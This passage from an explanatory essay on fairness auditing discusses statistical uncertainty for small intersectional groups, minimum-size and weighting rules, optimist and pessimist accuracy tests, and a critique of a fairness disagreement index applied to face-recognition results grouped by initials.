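| Asian and Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −27.1 to 4.1 | −20.3 to 7.3 | −17.6 to 17.6 |
| White women over 65 | 210 | −18.2 to −12.3 | −17.8 to −11.8 | −17.4 to −11.5 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −13.0 to −9.7 | −13.0 to −9.8 | −12.7 to −9.7 |

The precision in the first row is absurd, because two people cannot establish a group's rate to within about a point. The model apparently predicted a low income for both girls. Resampling two identical results always gives the same result, so the bootstrap shows no uncertainty in this group. The Bayesian method starts by assuming that every rate is equally likely and updates that assumption with the data, so two people hardly narrow the range. Its results for tiny groups depend on the starting assumption, but for groups of 210 or more,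 all three methods nearly agree.

Ferrara and colleagues use the Bayesian method whenever either the group or everyone else has fewer than 30 positive or fewer than 30 negative predictions. They also calculate when a group is too small for any result to be significant. If a model rejects 90% of the population, a group needs at least 35 members before an auditor can conclude that the model disadvantages it, even if the model rejects all of them.

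Their method also adapts to the size of large groups. Many auditors ignore gaps below 10 points and flag larger ones. In the Adult dataset, this rule would flag some small groups whose gaps could be due to chance and miss a smaller but statistically clear gap in a large group. Significance tests can't determine whether a clear gap of a few points matters.

### What a minimum group size costs

The simplest remedy is to leave out groups below a certain size. This prevents false alarms, but then nobody checks how the system treats the people in those groups. Lum and colleagues warn that it can further marginalize already marginalized groups.

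Giving small groups less weight has a similar effect. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) criticizes a well-known criterion that multiplies each group's gap by its share of the population and compares the result with a fixed limit. If the limit is 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the data has no protection, because even the largest possible gap would pass. The criterion also discourages collecting more data on small groups, since a group with a large gap may pass only while the data include few of its members.

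They propose two tests of whether a model meets a minimum standard, such as 70% accuracy, for every group. The optimist's test passes a model unless the data show that it falls short, while the pessimist's test passes it only if the data show that it meets the standard. For a group of 50, a model with 30 to 39 correct predictions would pass the first test and fail the second. The pessimist's test seems the better choice where errors are serious, such as in medical care. It also gives the developer of a good model a reason to collect more data, because a larger sample makes it easier to show that the model meets the standard.

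Neither test solves the problem of having many small groups. Himmelreich and colleagues calculate that combining six characteristics, including nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or regions, produces 2,592 groups. Testing each at the 5% level would raise about 130 false alarms even if the model were perfectly fair. Correcting for multiple tests would make real bias in small groups even harder to find. Gopalan, Narodytska and colleagues (2022) point out in *KL Divergence Estimation with Multi-group Attribution* that if two samples include nobody from a subgroup, a researcher can infer that it is rare in both populations but nothing about how its members differ between them. An auditor can then only collect more data or report that the question is open.

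### Groups defined by initials

Researchers also disagree about how often fairness measures conflict on the same model. Alsayed (2026), in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, tested two face recognition models, FaceNet and ArcFace, on deciding whether two photographs showed the same person. The photographs came from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public dataset with no demographic labels, so Alsayed grouped people by the first letter of their name.

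The Fairness Disagreement Index gives equal weight to two quantities: how much the measures differ once rescaled to between 0 and 1, and how differently they rank the groups. A value of 0 means complete agreement. The index was between 1.10 and 1.14 for FaceNet, depending on the cut-off, and between 0.99 and 1.05 for ArcFace. Alsayed regards values above 1 as substantial disagreement. The paper also defines a Wasserstein distance between the groups' scores, but leaves it out of the index because its scale is different. The results therefore do not show whether whole-distribution measures disagree with the others.

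The disagreement may also be partly an artefact. The paper gives these representative results for one cut-off:

| Initials | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–F | 90% | 5% | 3% |
| G–L | 88% | 6% | 4% |
| M–R | 85% | 8% | 5% |
| S–Z | 83% | 10% | 6% |

By all three measures, the models work best for the first group and worst for the last. But the formula as printed gives an index of about 0.9 for this table, because it combines accuracy, where higher is better, with error rates, where lower is better, without reversing either. Replacing accuracy with the share of wrong answers lowers the index to 0.02.

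The table is more useful as an illustration of noise. Initials should have almost nothing to do with how well a model recognizes a face, but accuracy differs by 7 points between the first group and the last. An auditor who found the same gap between two ethnic groups in these photographs would need to check how often arbitrary groups of the same size differ by as much.
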